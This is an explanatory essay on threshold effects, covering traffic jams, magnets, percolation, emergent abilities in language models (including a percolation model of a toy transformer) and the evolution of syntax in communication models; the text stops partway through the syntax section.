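# Threshold effects: how gradual increases can produce new abilities

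## What a threshold effect is and how to recognise one

A threshold effect occurs when a small increase in some quantity greatly changes what a system can do or gives it a new ability. Physicists have studied such effects in magnets and boiling liquids for over a century. Psychologists and AI researchers have since reported similar effects in animals, children and language models (programs that learn to continue a text), but they often disagree about whether the change was sudden.

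Traffic is an everyday example. Tadaki, Kikuchi and colleagues (2013), in *Phase transition in traffic jam experiment on a circuit*, had students drive identical small cars round a 314-metre ring in an indoor baseball stadium in Nagoya. The ring had no narrow sections or obstacles that forced anyone to stop. With 25 cars the traffic ran smoothly. With 28 or more, jams formed on their own, and in one run with 30 cars a cluster of stopped cars drifted backwards round the ring at about 20 kilometres an hour. When one driver slows a little, the driver behind has to brake as well. If the gaps between cars are wide, the disturbance dies out after a few cars, but if they are short, each driver brakes slightly harder than the one in front until cars come to a stop. The number of cars needed for a jam depends on how people drive. On the first day the students were so cautious that their speeds did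 not become more uneven as the number of cars increased, and the researchers left most of that day's runs out of the analysis.

The textbook physical example is a magnet, which loses its magnetism above a certain temperature. Each atom acts as a tiny magnet, which physicists call a spin. Neighbouring spins tend to line up, and heat disrupts this alignment. Kadanoff (2009), in *More is the Same; Phase Transitions and Mean Field Theories*, derives the simplest equation for the alignment by replacing each spin's neighbours with their average: m = tanh(m × Tc/T). Here m is the average alignment (0 for none, 1 for complete), T is the temperature, Tc is the critical temperature, and tanh is an S-shaped function that levels off at 1. Above Tc, the only solution is m = 0. The alignment is already about 17% when the temperature is 1% below Tc, and about 53% when it is 10% below.

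The control variable is the quantity that someone turns up or down, such as the density of cars or the temperature. The order parameter measures the structure whose formation changes the system's behaviour. In the magnet it is the average alignment, and in a network it can be the share of nodes in the largest connected cluster. In physics, a phase transition is a change at a critical value of the control variable. It is perfectly sharp only in an infinitely large system.

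### Jumps, steep rises and effects of the chart

People use "sudden" to mean a true discontinuity, a steep but continuous rise, or a smooth rise that looks abrupt because of how it was measured or plotted.

When water boils at a fixed pressure, its density jumps from that of liquid to that of steam, with no value in between. The cooling magnet's alignment rises from zero very steeply but continuously. Physicists call both of these phase transitions (the first "first-order", the second "continuous"), although outside physics the phrase nearly always suggests a jump. In a crossover, one kind of behaviour gives way to another with no sharp point at all, however large the system. Traffic may be an example. *Phase Transitions in Traffic Models* concludes that a large class of models with some randomness in the driving should show only a smooth crossover between free flow and jams, though a ring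 with room for a few dozen cars is too small to settle the question.

Performance on the same task can jump in one network and improve gradually in another. In *Phase Transitions in Attention*, Lavie, Fischer and colleagues (2026) trained very small networks to output, at each position in a sequence, the symbol just before it. The networks used attention, the component with which a language model weighs the other symbols in a text when it computes an output. In one version, softmax attention, the weights must add up to one; in the other, linear attention, they need not. The researchers varied the amount of training data. With softmax attention, the error dropped abruptly at around 300 training sequences. With linear attention, it fell fast but continuously at first, levelled off, and then declined slowly as the copying pattern sharpened. The researchers attribute the difference to the number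 of competing solutions. Softmax attention has two, one that barely copies and one that copies well, with no solution in between. At about 300 sequences, the second becomes the better one. The task and the measure of error were the same in both versions, so neither can explain why only one jumped.

Often, though, the measure does explain the suddenness. *Emergent abilities and grokking* (Windows on Theory, 2023) gives the example of an athlete training to jump a one-metre hurdle. The height of the jumps grows smoothly with training, while the chance of clearing the hurdle rises sharply. Suppose the jumps scatter around their average with a standard deviation of 5 centimetres. An athlete who averages 90 centimetres clears the hurdle about 2% of the time, one who averages a metre half the time, and one who averages 110 centimetres about 98% of the time. The athlete really has gained the ability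 to clear the hurdle, but the gain looks sudden because success is measured against a fixed height. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) argued similarly that a researcher's choice of score can make steady improvement in language models look like a sudden gain.

The horizontal axis can also make steady growth look sudden. A logarithmic axis gives equal width to every doubling. If a score rises by half a point for each billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a language model), it gains half a point between 1 and 2 billion and 32 points between 64 and 128 billion, but both steps have the same width on the chart. A straight line becomes a curve that stays nearly flat for a long stretch and then rises steeply. Mind Matters' *A Graph Can Tell a Story* (2023) made this complaint about charts of language-model abilities, where readers have to look closely to notice the logarithmic axis.

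*Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025) reports much-cited results on three-digit addition. A model with 6 billion parameters got 1% of the sums right, one with 13 billion got 8%, and one with 175 billion got 80%.

| Step in model size | Gain in accuracy | Slope on a linear axis (gain per added billion) | Slope on a logarithmic axis (gain per doubling) |
|---|---|---|---|
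| 6 to 13 billion | 7 points | 1.0 point | 6.3 points |
| 13 to 175 billion | 72 points | 0.44 points | 19 points |

After 13 billion parameters, the curve becomes three times as steep on the logarithmic chart, which looks like a take-off, but less than half as steep on the linear chart. There is no model between 13 and 175 billion parameters, so neither chart shows what happened in that range. Accuracy may have climbed evenly, or it may have jumped at 20 billion and then levelled off.

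Some jumps remain when the axis is changed. In *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, Wei redrew one of the disputed charts with a linear axis and still found a spike between 7 and 13 billion parameters. Wei was among the researchers who in 2022 defined emergent abilities as those absent in smaller models and present in larger ones. He also defends the logarithmic axis as the natural choice, because developers enlarge their models by multiples. Google's PaLM, for example, had versions with 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters. That seems a fair reason to draw the chart that way, but it doesn't justify reading a bend in the line as a threshold.

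### Why a finite system can only rise steeply

In statistical physics, a magnet's average behaviour is calculated from a single sum, with one term for every possible arrangement of the spins. Each term changes smoothly with temperature and magnetic field. A finite magnet has finitely many arrangements, and a finite sum of smooth terms is smooth, so its average alignment can never truly jump unless the sum is infinite. Physicists took a while to accept this. Kadanoff retells how the audience at a 1937 meeting in memory of the physicist Johannes van der Waals could not agree whether this kind of sum could explain a sharp transition, and the chairman, Hendrik Kramers, put the question to a vote.

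The change from down to up becomes sharper as the system grows. For one spin in a magnetic field of strength h, the average alignment is tanh(h), which runs from −1 (always down) to +1 (always up). If N spins are locked together so that they point either all up or all down, the average becomes tanh(N × h). To move the average from −0.96 to +0.96, the field must change by 4 units for a single spin, by 0.04 for a hundred, and by 0.000004 for a million. A gram of iron holds about 10²² atoms, and at that size no instrument could distinguish the rise from a jump, although the curve is still continuous.

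Researchers can use this sharpening as a test. If they measure the same change in systems of several sizes and the rise is steeper in larger systems, they can estimate what an infinite system would do. This method, called finite-size scaling, requires care. *Recent advances in percolation theory and its applications* (2015) describes it for percolation, the formation of one system-wide connected cluster as links are added to a network. Researchers at first claimed a true discontinuity in explosive percolation, a mild variation on the standard model, and it became one of the hardest cases in the field to classify.

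The smoothness argument applies to averages over many runs, but a single run can still change abruptly. In any one run, the ring of cars either jams or does not, even if the probability of a jam rises smoothly with each added car.

### Turing's atomic pile and Anderson's molecules

The idea that minds might have a threshold of this kind is about as old as the computer. The mathematician Alan Turing (1950) compared a mind with an atomic pile, an early kind of nuclear reactor, when answering the objection that a machine can only do what people tell it to do. A neutron that enters a small pile causes a disturbance that dies away, but in a large enough pile the disturbance keeps growing. Turing thought most human minds were "subcritical", meaning that an idea put to them produces on average less than one idea in reply. He thought a smallish proportion were supercritical, and that in these minds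 an idea may grow into a whole theory. Animal minds, he thought, were very definitely subcritical. He then asked whether anyone could make a supercritical machine.

If each idea prompts r further ideas on average, and each of those prompts r more, then one idea leads to an average total of 1 + r + r² + … = 1/(1 − r) ideas if r is below 1. That makes 2 ideas at r = 0.5, 10 at r = 0.9 and 100 at r = 0.99. At r = 1 the average has no limit. So even an increase of one hundredth in r can change the outcome in kind. Turing had no measurement of r for any mind and did not claim to have one. He called the passage making this comparison one of his "recitations tending to produce belief".

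The physicist Philip Anderson (1972) had better evidence, though for molecules. In *More Is Different*, he argued against the view that anyone who knows the laws governing the parts can work out how the whole behaves. An ammonia molecule is a small pyramid of one nitrogen and three hydrogen atoms, and it inverts, or turns itself inside out, about 30 billion times a second. Hydrogen phosphide, which is twice as heavy, inverts at a tenth of that rate. Nobody has seen phosphorus trifluoride, which is heavier still, invert at any measurable rate. Sugar molecules, with about 40 atoms, never invert, and those that living things make all keep the same left- or right-handed twist. The same laws govern all these molecules, but the idea of a lasting twist applies to sugar and not to ammonia. Anderson added that even for very large collections of atoms, transitions are mathematically sharp only in the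 limit of unlimited size.

Anderson's title later became a slogan for sudden jumps, which is not quite what he meant. Krakauer and colleagues read his "different" as referring to new variables and new rules at the larger scale, such as the pressure and flow of a liquid, which engineers can use without tracking individual molecules. Such a change need not be abrupt. Anderson's idea reached AI through a blog post by the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt, according to an explainer from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). Steinhardt defined emergence as qualitative change that arises from an increase in scale, and the 2022 definition of emergent abilities drew on his.

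### Working memory, and how language models learn

Working memory is the small amount of information a mind can hold and use at once. Someone who multiplies 23 by 4 without paper has to keep 80 in mind while working out 3 times 4. Most people who try 2,347 times 86 this way forget one of the partial results, although they know every rule the calculation requires. An observer can therefore mistake a limit on working memory for ignorance of the rules.

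A language model starts as a mathematical function with billions of parameters set at random. Developers cut a huge body of text into tokens (words or pieces of words). For each position in the text, the model computes a probability for every possible next token. A procedure called backpropagation then adjusts all the parameters slightly to make the actual next token a little more probable. Training repeats this an enormous number of times, without anyone programming in rules of grammar or arithmetic.

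Loss is the average error of these predictions. The error is usually measured as the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct token, which is 0.69 for a probability of one half, 2.3 for one tenth, and 0 for a probability of one. A model's scale is the size of its training, measured in parameters, data and computation. As scale increases, loss falls along a smooth curve that researchers can extend to larger models with some confidence. Performance on individual tasks changes less smoothly, as CSET notes, and most of the argument about thresholds in AI comes from this difference.

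Researchers mostly use benchmarks, fixed sets of questions with known answers, to measure what a model can do. A common score is exact match, which gives credit only if the whole answer is right. A continuous metric gives graded credit, for instance according to the probability the model assigned to the correct answer. If the question is 15 + 23, exact match gives 37 and −2.591 the same score of zero. Wei, who gives this example, thinks this is appropriate because a person who asks for a sum wants the correct one. But exact match is poorly suited to finding out whether a model is getting closer to the ability.

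### What to ask of each case

With any alleged threshold effect, it helps to establish what increases, what appears, and how the first causes the second. On the Nagoya ring, the number of cars per metre increases and a jam appears, because braking grows from car to car.

Evidence that the jump is real is harder to specify. If a rise stays steep on a linear axis, under a score that gives partial credit, and with measurements filling the gaps between the original sizes, it is probably not an artefact of the chart. A rise that gets steeper in larger systems is stronger evidence. So is finding two distinct states at the same value of the control variable. With 28 to 30 cars, Tadaki and colleagues recorded both free and jammed flow at a single density, which a steep slope alone would not produce. Krakauer and colleagues would keep the word "emergence" for cases in which the inside of the system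 has reorganised so that a simpler description of it now works. No performance curve can show this, so by their standard a leap in a benchmark score proves little until someone has looked inside the model, and an ability that developed gradually might still qualify.

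## Percolation: scattered links joining into one cluster

Broadbent and Hammersley began percolation theory in 1957 with a model of fluid moving through a medium with randomly blocked channels, according to *Combinatorial Properties of The Giant Under Supercritical Percolation* (2026). The fluid can travel far only if enough open channels connect. The mathematics does not depend on the fluid, and researchers have since applied it to children's word networks and to what a language model learns from its training text.

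### The giant-cluster equation

The simplest version, which the mathematicians Paul Erdős and Alfréd Rényi made famous, has n nodes, and each pair is linked independently with the same probability p. Each node then has c = p × (n − 1) links on average. This average is the control variable, and the order parameter is S, the share of nodes in the largest cluster.

An equation for S takes only a few lines. Pick a node at random. The chance that it belongs to the giant cluster is S, so the chance that it stays outside is 1 − S. It stays outside only if none of the other n − 1 nodes connects it to the giant. Any one of them does so with probability p × S, because the link has to exist and the node at the other end has to be in the giant cluster itself. So 1 − S = (1 − pS)^(n−1). For a large network the right-hand side is very nearly exp(−cS), which gives

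S = 1 − exp(−cS).

S = 0 always solves this equation. Substituting S = 1 into the right-hand side and repeatedly feeding the result back in shows whether there is another solution. With c = 0.9, the values run 0.59, 0.41, 0.31, 0.24 and keep shrinking towards zero. With c = 1.5, they run 0.78, 0.69, 0.64 and settle at 0.58.

| Average links per node (c) | Links in a network of a million nodes | Share in the largest cluster (S) |
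|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 450,000 | about 0 |
| 1.1 | 550,000 | 0.18 |
| 1.5 | 750,000 | 0.58 |
| 2 | 1,000,000 | 0.80 |

The threshold is at c = 1, for the same reason that Turing's chain of ideas has its threshold at r = 1. Exploring a cluster link by link leads to an average of c new nodes from each node. The search dies out if c is below 1 but may never stop if c is above 1.

S grows continuously from 0 as c passes 1, though people often say that the giant cluster appears suddenly. Its slope jumps from 0 to 2 at the threshold, so just above it S is roughly 2 × (c − 1). At c = 1.01, the giant cluster holds only about 2% of the nodes. The magnet's alignment rises much more steeply just below its critical temperature.

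The description above applies to an infinitely large network. In a finite network of n nodes, the largest cluster below the threshold grows only with the logarithm of n, as *Asymptotic properties of random monomial ideals* (2026) describes. At the threshold, the largest cluster has on the order of n^(2/3) nodes, which is about 10,000 (1%) in a network of a million and about a million (0.1%) in a network of a billion. This share shrinks towards zero as the network grows, as expected if the transition is continuous.

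A giant cluster also leaves many nodes out. To connect every node, the average number of links per node, c, has to reach about ln n, which is 14 for a million nodes. The obstacle is nodes with no links. Each node has an exp(−c) chance of having none, so a million nodes will usually include a few of these until c is around 14. An ability that needs most of the pieces joined could therefore appear far earlier than one that needs all of them.

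### What mathematicians mean by a sharp threshold

A network property is monotone if adding links can never destroy it, as with being connected or containing a triangle. *Every monotone graph property has a sharp threshold* (Friedgut and Kalai, 1996) proves a conjecture by Nathan Linial that covers all such properties. Suppose a property of a network with n nodes holds with some small probability ε, say 1%, when the link probability is p. Then it holds with probability at least 1 − ε once p has risen by a constant times log(1/2ε)/log n. This window shrinks to zero as n grows, but the bound on it falls slowly, only halving between a thousand nodes and a million.

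"Sharp" here describes how the probability of a yes-or-no property changes, and doesn't imply that any measured quantity jumps. For example, the equation gives S = 0.10 at c = 1.054. As c rises from 1.048 to 1.059, the largest cluster grows from 9% to 11% of the nodes, and in a very large network the probability that it holds at least a tenth of them rises from nearly 0 to nearly 1. The one-metre hurdle works the same way, except that here the scatter around the average disappears as the network grows, so the switch gets sharper.

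The theorem is also weaker than its title suggests. In a network of a million nodes, the giant cluster forms at p = 1/n, or one millionth, while 1/log n is about 0.07. A window that wide is useless for studying a change that happens near one millionth. Mathematicians later adopted a stricter definition, described in the survey *Discrete mathematics*, under which a threshold is sharp only if the window is narrow compared with p.

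Many network properties do not have a sharp threshold. A random network with c links per node contains about c³/6 triangles on average, and the chance of at least one is 1 − exp(−c³/6). That chance is 15% at c = 1, 74% at c = 2 and 99% at c = 3, whether the network has a thousand nodes or a billion. Friedgut (1999), in *Sharp thresholds of graph properties, and the k-sat problem*, showed that any property without a sharp threshold can be approximated by whether the network contains one of a fixed list of small patterns. The rule of thumb in *Combinatorial theorems relative to a random set* (2014) is that properties of the whole network, such as connectedness, have sharp thresholds and local ones do not. The same rule seems a useful guess for abilities, though nobody has proved anything like it for them.

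### Explosive percolation

In 2000 the computer scientist Dimitris Achlioptas asked a workshop whether a simple selection rule could shift the point at which the giant cluster forms. In an Achlioptas process, a computer draws two candidate links at each step and adds only one. To delay the giant cluster, it adds the link that merges the smaller clusters. Medium-sized clusters then accumulate, with none growing much larger than the others, until hardly any small ones remain and a few more links join the rest together.

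Achlioptas, D'Souza and Spencer reported in *Science* in 2009 that S jumped in their simulations. Every percolation transition known until then had been continuous, and the alleged jump gave "explosive percolation" its name. *Explosive percolation in graphs* (2011) recounts how further simulations soon raised doubts by showing that the cluster sizes at the threshold followed a power law (many small clusters, a few large ones, and no typical size), which is usual for continuous transitions but strange for a jump.

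Da Costa and colleagues (2010), in *"Explosive Percolation" Transition is Actually Continuous*, explained why a continuous transition had looked like a sudden jump in simulations. Just past the threshold, S, the largest cluster's share of the nodes, grows as a power of the distance from the threshold. That power is 1 in ordinary percolation but about 0.0555 in the version they solved. Leaving constant factors aside, S is already 0.46 when the network is one millionth past the threshold, and it is as small as 0.1 only within 10⁻¹⁸ of the threshold. Adding a single link moves a network by less than that only if the network has about 10¹⁸ nodes, far more than any simulation has.

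A year later, Riordan and Warnke (2011) proved in *Achlioptas process phase transitions are continuous* that the transition is continuous for every Achlioptas process. According to *Recent advances in percolation theory and its applications*, their argument also covers every rule that chooses among a fixed number of randomly drawn nodes.

The proof makes little practical difference in a real network of a million nodes, where the cluster still grows to include much of the network while only a tiny fraction of the links is added. It matters more for interpreting curves. The physicists knew the exact rule for adding links and could simulate networks of many sizes, yet they mistook a steep rise for a jump. Researchers who study language models usually have only a handful of model sizes and no known rule, so they have less evidence for telling the two apart.

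### A transformer that learns an artificial language

In *A Percolation Model of Emergence*, Lubana, Kawaguchi and colleagues (2025) applied percolation to a transformer, the kind of neural network behind current language models. They invented a language so that they would know every regularity in the training data. Its grammar determines the order of the parts of speech, and its type constraints determine which words may go together. In their English illustration, a tall man may walk to a building but a tall telephone may not. The actual words are codes such as "subj5" and "descriptor1496", so the model can't use anything from English.

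The language has 900 entities (the subjects and objects of sentences) and 18,000 properties, split evenly into ten classes with no overlap. Every property of a class is valid for every entity in that class. But the researchers allowed only a random 15% of the valid pairs to appear in the training sentences, so a model that only memorised pairs would never learn the other 85%.

The model was tiny, with two layers of two attention heads each. About 80% of its training was writing valid sentences freely. The rest was split between unscrambling sentences and writing sentences that contain given words. Each training step used 128 newly generated sentences, so sentences almost never repeated, and the number of steps measures the amount of data. The researchers averaged their results over three runs.

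The model learned the grammar first. It began to produce grammatical sentences after about 100 steps, and its attention heads soon reflected sentence structure. It was still poor at unscrambling, although it started to put a larger share of individual words in the right place at the same time.

At around 1,000 steps, just as grammaticality first reached its maximum, the model learned which verbs go with which subjects and objects, and its score on these constraints rose from almost nothing to almost perfect. The loss dropped suddenly. Shortly afterwards, the loss on the narrower tasks also dropped suddenly, and the scores on those tasks jumped. Most of this gain came from sentences that need only grammar and verbs. On descriptive sentences, which attribute a property such as "tall" to an entity, the model chose a valid property just over 10% of the time, about the rate expected from guessing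 among ten classes.

At around 10,000 steps the descriptive score also began to climb, eventually reaching 30 to 35%. Lubana and colleagues estimate that a model relying on memorised pairs would have scored about 15% when the climb began, and 20% at best, so the model must have been accepting pairs that it had never seen together. The slope of the score changed at this point, but the score did not jump. It rose in proportion to the logarithm of the number of steps, so each further percentage point took more data than the one before.

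These changes appear in both the loss and the share of words that the model puts in the right place, so an all-or-nothing score can't explain them. The later improvement in the share of words is so small that it is visible only when the chart is magnified.

### The three-part definition

Lubana and colleagues think that the word "emergence" has covered too many different things. By their definition, a capability emerges as some quantity grows (data, computation or parameters) if three conditions hold:

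- performance improves discontinuously on a task that requires the capability;
- several tasks show such an improvement at the same time;
- the model learns a regularity in the data, and its progress on the capability tracks the learning of that regularity.

These conditions require much more than a steep curve on one benchmark. The third is the hardest to meet, because researchers have to identify the regularity and measure it separately. In the artificial language, grammaticality and the type checks serve as order parameters. Researchers can measure both without testing unscrambling, and both change shortly before unscrambling performance does.

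The word "discontinuously" is a poor fit, because the percolation model that Lubana and colleagues propose has a continuous transition. Taken literally, the published wording would exclude the ability that the model is supposed to explain. Their 2024 preprint uses "nonlinear" in the same condition, which suits the results better.

### Percolation between entities and properties

A model could infer that a lawyer can be stoic even if no training sentence said so. Suppose the training sentences are "a man walks", "a man is stoic" and "a lawyer walks". Because "lawyer" and "man" share a property, the lawyer may share the man's other properties too. The sentences can be drawn as a graph with entities on one side, properties on the other, and a link between each pair that appears in training. A path then runs from "lawyer" through "walks" and "man" to "stoic". If the only other sentence is "a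 telephone rings", no path connects "lawyer" to "rings", so the model can't infer a link between them.

The researchers write this as a matrix D, with a row for each entity, a column for each property, and a 1 wherever the data contain the pair. Each entry of DDᵀ, the product of D and its transpose, gives the number of properties two entities share. The matrix (DDᵀ)ⁿD has a positive entry for every entity and property joined by a path of at most 2n + 1 links. In the example, the entry for the stoic lawyer is 0 in D and 1 in DDᵀD, while the entry for the ringing lawyer is 0 for every n.

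The threshold follows from the same reasoning as c = 1, except that a search now alternates between entities and properties. With E entities, K properties and a fraction p of all pairs linked, an entity has about pK links and a property about pE. A cluster can grow without limit once pK × pE exceeds 1, so the threshold is p = 1/√(EK), or about √(EK) links in total.

One class has 90 entities and 1,800 properties, which makes 162,000 possible pairs. The threshold is the square root of that number, about 402 links, or 0.25% of all pairs. At that point an entity has about 4.5 links on average and a property has 0.22, and the product of these two averages is 1.

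Percolation can connect many entities and properties from few examples here. At 805 links, twice the threshold, the two-sided version of the giant-cluster equation gives one cluster containing about 96% of the entities and 35% of the properties. Roughly a third of all entity-property pairs then have a path between them, although only 0.5% of these pairs appear in the data. Most of the properties outside the cluster haven't yet appeared in any sentence.

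### How well the prediction matched the runs

If each training step adds new links, the number of steps needed to reach the threshold should grow with the square root of the number of properties. Lubana and colleagues varied the number of properties from 14,800 to 38,800, a 2.6-fold increase that should delay the transition 1.6-fold. To test this prediction, they divided the step count in each run by a power of the number of properties and looked for the power that made the curves bend at the same place. The table gives the powers they found and the delay each one implies over the whole range.

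| Measure | Power with 900 entities | Implied delay | Power with 1,800 entities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verb constraints | none | none | none |
| Valid properties in freely written sentences | 0.5 | 1.6-fold | 0.5 |
| Probability given to a valid property in free writing | 0.5 to 1.0, nearer 0.5 | 1.6- to 2.6-fold | 0.5 to 1.0, nearer 0.5 |
| Unscrambling descriptive sentences | 1.5 | 4.2-fold | about 2 |

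The first two rows support the theory. Extra descriptive properties delayed the learning of descriptive pairs by about the expected amount and didn't affect the verbs, which are a good control. But the match is less precise than "0.5" makes it look. For free writing, the researchers judged the power by how well the curves lined up. For some measures they also had to rescale the vertical axis, because they couldn't directly measure the largest cluster inside the model. And a 2.6-fold range makes it hard to tell a power of 0.5 from one of 0.7.

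Unscrambling doesn't follow this pattern. A separate method, which fits two straight lines to each curve and finds where they meet, gave a power of 1.4, so the mismatch isn't an accident of lining up curves. Lubana and colleagues can't explain it, but they suspect that the model needs further mechanisms for unscrambling, and that the time this takes depends on how complex the language is.

The theory also predicts the rise in the descriptive score much too early. About a quarter of the sentences are descriptive, so each step includes about 32 pairs. The ten classes together need about 4,025 links, which the data supply in roughly the first 130 steps. But the score starts to rise only at around step 10,000, long after the graph of pairs in the data has become connected. A link must therefore require a pair to appear more than once.

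The simple theory correctly predicts how far the threshold shifts as properties are added, but not the step at which it occurs. Suppose instead that a pair counts only after four sightings, the number the researchers assume when they estimate what memorising could achieve. A rough calculation then puts the threshold at about step 7,300, which is close to the observed step. But the threshold would no longer grow with the square root of the number of properties, because each pair is seen less often when there are more properties. The delay over the tested range would be about 2.3-fold instead of 1.6-fold.

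Other experiments also suggest that one sighting is too few. Chang, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing Pattern Matching and Its Limits on Compositional Task Structures*, trained models on a made-up function of three symbols, in which the first two combine into a hidden intermediate value. Two opening pairs are interchangeable if they have the same intermediate value, and the training data give evidence of this when both pairs lead to the same answer in the same context. A model can in principle work out the answer for any input that a chain of such swaps connects to one it has seen. With 50 symbols, and with one shared context counted as enough for a swap, 5,000 examples connected every test input. But even with 10,000 examples, the model learned inputs supported by few shared contexts slowly and well-supported ones quickly. On inputs outside the connected region, it never did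 better than chance. Chang and colleagues also proved how the amount of data needed grows with the number of symbols, and the growth they measured in models from 68 million to 1.5 billion parameters agreed with the proof.

### From the toy language to real models

The experiments with the artificial language show that a transformer can acquire a general regularity at a fairly definite point, that narrower skills can follow soon after, and that someone who knows the regularity can predict roughly how the point will move. This prediction is possible because the researchers wrote the regularities themselves, and nobody has a list of the regularities of English. The experiments also vary the amount of data for one small model, so they don't show what happens when a model gets bigger, which is what most claims about emergent abilities are about.

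The separate classes also make the task easier. Since no property belongs to two classes, an entity and a property fit together whenever a path connects them. In English, a lawyer and a telephone can both be loud, so a path leads from "lawyer" through "loud" and "telephone" to "rings". A model that relied on connection alone would wrongly accept that a lawyer rings. To avoid this error, it would have to distinguish densely linked groups from the stray links between them. The 2024 preprint notes that the threshold for detecting such groups scales in the same way as the percolation threshold, which is encouraging, but none of the languages in the experiments have overlapping classes. Lubana and colleagues suggest studying Pythia next, a family of open models with saved copies from many stages of training.

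Some of the same researchers later tried something related on a full-sized model. In *ICLR: In-Context Learning of Representations*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2025) placed unrelated words such as "apple" and "sand" on a grid, took a random walk across it, and gave the list of visited words to Llama-3.1-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters. The model had to continue the list with a neighbour of the last word. As the list got longer, the model's internal representations of the words came to mirror the grid. Its accuracy began to rise fast soon after the representations of neighbouring words had come closest together. Copying neighbours from earlier in the list could not explain how accuracy rose.

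So the structure came before the performance, as the third condition of the definition requires, and this time in a model trained on ordinary text. But the experiment varied the length of the list given to an already trained model, so it has no direct bearing on training or scale. Park and colleagues also describe the reorganisation as sudden in their summary, but in the caption to their main chart they write that the model develops its representation "continuously".

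Other researchers look for the clusters in the data instead of in the learner. In *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (2024), each cluster of similar data points stands for one function that a model has to learn. Near the percolation threshold, a few clusters are huge and very many are small. If the model learns the largest first, its total loss falls smoothly even though it learns the functions one at a time. *Representation Learning on a Random Lattice* (Brill, 2025) uses a similar picture to classify the features that networks learn. If something like this is right, a model's loss can fall smoothly while its abilities appear suddenly.

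The overview *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) states the percolation idea in its most general form, that a capability appears if and only if a graph of learned regularities percolates. The experiments don't yet support a claim this strong. In the artificial language, the graph of pairs in the data had been connected for thousands of steps before the ability showed, so the claim depends mainly on which links the model had learned, and the researchers couldn't measure that directly. Applying the claim to a capability such as arithmetic or translation would first require someone to specify the nodes and links.

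## Combined signals: when parts outdo a list of whole messages

Two nouns and two verbs make four sentences. Learning a separate signal for each sentence would also mean learning four signals, so combining words saves nothing. With ten nouns and ten verbs, 20 words can replace 100 separate signals. Adding ten words for places multiplies the number of possible messages by ten, so 30 words can express 1,000 messages.

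Around 2000 the mathematical biologist Martin Nowak, working with David Krakauer, Joshua Plotkin and Vincent Jansen, tried to work out when natural selection would favour animals that communicate in this way. *Major Transitions in Language Evolution* (Plotkin and Nowak, 2001) sets out the full series of models, from single calls to two-word sentences. In these models, communication is a game in which speaker and listener both benefit when a message gets through. Individuals who communicate better leave more offspring, who learn the same signals.

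### The error limit

Suppose an animal signals by pitch, and its voice ranges from 0 to 1. Listeners confuse pitches that are close together. Plotkin and Nowak set the similarity of two signals a distance d apart at exp(−αd), where a larger α means sharper hearing. The chance of hearing a signal correctly is 1 divided by the sum of its similarities to every signal in the repertoire, itself included. The fitness of the system is the sum of these chances, which is the average number of messages heard correctly if the animal sends each one once.

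With α = 10 and evenly spaced pitches, an animal can convey 2.0 messages with two signals, 4.4 with five and 5.6 with eleven. Adding more signals then gains it almost nothing. It can convey 5.8 messages with 21 signals and still only 5.8 with 41, because each new pitch makes its neighbours harder to tell apart. Plotkin and Nowak give an upper limit of 1 + α/2, which is 6 here, for any number of signals in any arrangement.

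Extra signals can do harm if some messages matter more than others. Say a leopard call is worth 10 units of fitness and listeners always understand it. If the animal adds a similar call for fruit, worth 1 unit, and listeners confuse the two a fifth of the time, the total fitness from calling falls from 10 to 8.8. Selection would then keep the repertoire small. Vervet monkeys have a handful of calls, and the best studied are those for leopards, eagles and snakes.

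### Stringing sounds into words

The ceiling applies to single sounds. If the animal with eleven pitches uses them in pairs, it has 121 possible words, and about 31 messages get through. With three pitches per word, about 174 get through. Each added sound multiplies fitness by 5.6 but makes each word less reliable. Listeners hear a single pitch correctly about half the time and a string of three only 13% of the time.

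A community can avoid most of these errors by using only strings that are hard to confuse. In a language with just two sounds, each misheard 10% of the time, listeners get 73% of words right if all eight strings of three sounds are words. If only the two strings that repeat a single sound are words, listeners can go by the sound they hear most often and get 97% right, but the language then has two words instead of eight.

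Claude Shannon's noisy coding theorem of 1948 shows that longer words allow a language to have both a larger vocabulary and a lower error rate. Every noisy channel has a capacity C, which is about 0.53 bits per sound in this two-sound language. For any rate R below C, there are vocabularies of 2^(R×l) words, each l sounds long, whose error rate shrinks exponentially as l increases. At R = 0.5, the vocabulary doubles with every two added sounds. Plotkin and Nowak showed that fitness in their model equals the number of words times the share received correctly, so it can grow exponentially with word length.

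The theorem has a threshold at the capacity, C. In 1961 Jacob Wolfowitz proved that if a vocabulary grows at any rate above C, the error rate approaches 100% as words get longer. This threshold is perfectly sharp only for infinitely long words, much as a network's is only for infinitely many nodes. But an animal's fitness has no threshold at any particular word length.

### How many words a community can keep alive

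Nobody is born knowing a word, so each word has to pass from person to person faster than its speakers die. Plotkin and Nowak borrow a measure from epidemiology, the basic reproductive ratio, which for a disease is the number of people that one infected person infects when everyone else is susceptible. For a word it is the number of people who learn it from one person who knows it:

R = b × q × φ.

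Here b is the number of word-learning occasions in a lifetime, q is the chance of remembering a word after each occasion, and φ is the word's share of all the words spoken. The word dies out if R is below 1, but if R is above 1, the share of people who know it settles at 1 − 1/R. This is the same kind of threshold as c = 1 in a network, and here too the share grows continuously from zero as R rises above 1.

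With 10,000 occasions and a 10% chance of remembering, bq is 1,000. A word that makes up 0.2% of speech has R = 2, and half the community knows it. At 0.11% only 9% know it, and at 0.09% it disappears. If all words were equally common, the community could keep at most bq = 1,000 words. Real word frequencies roughly follow Zipf's law, under which the tenth most common word is a tenth as frequent as the most common one. The limit n then satisfies n × (0.577 + ln n) = bq, which gives only about 174 words, because rarer words fall below the threshold. By the same formula, keeping 10,000 words would take about a million learning occasions. *Lexical innovations are rarely passed on during one’s lifetime* (2024) applies the ratio to real words and notes that linguists have paid it little attention.

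### The syntax threshold

In *The evolution of syntactic communication* (2000), Nowak, Plotkin and Jansen compared two communities that talk about the same events. One has a signal for each whole event, and the other has nouns and verbs.

Suppose there are n objects and n actions, and a fraction p of the n² possible events are worth talking about. The first community has pn² signals and divides its learning occasions among them, so each signal has R = bq/(pn²). In the second community, a learner learns either a noun or a verb on each occasion. The learner also has to remember which it is, so the chance of remembering the word, qs, is slightly lower than q. Each of the 2n words therefore has R = b × qs/(2n).

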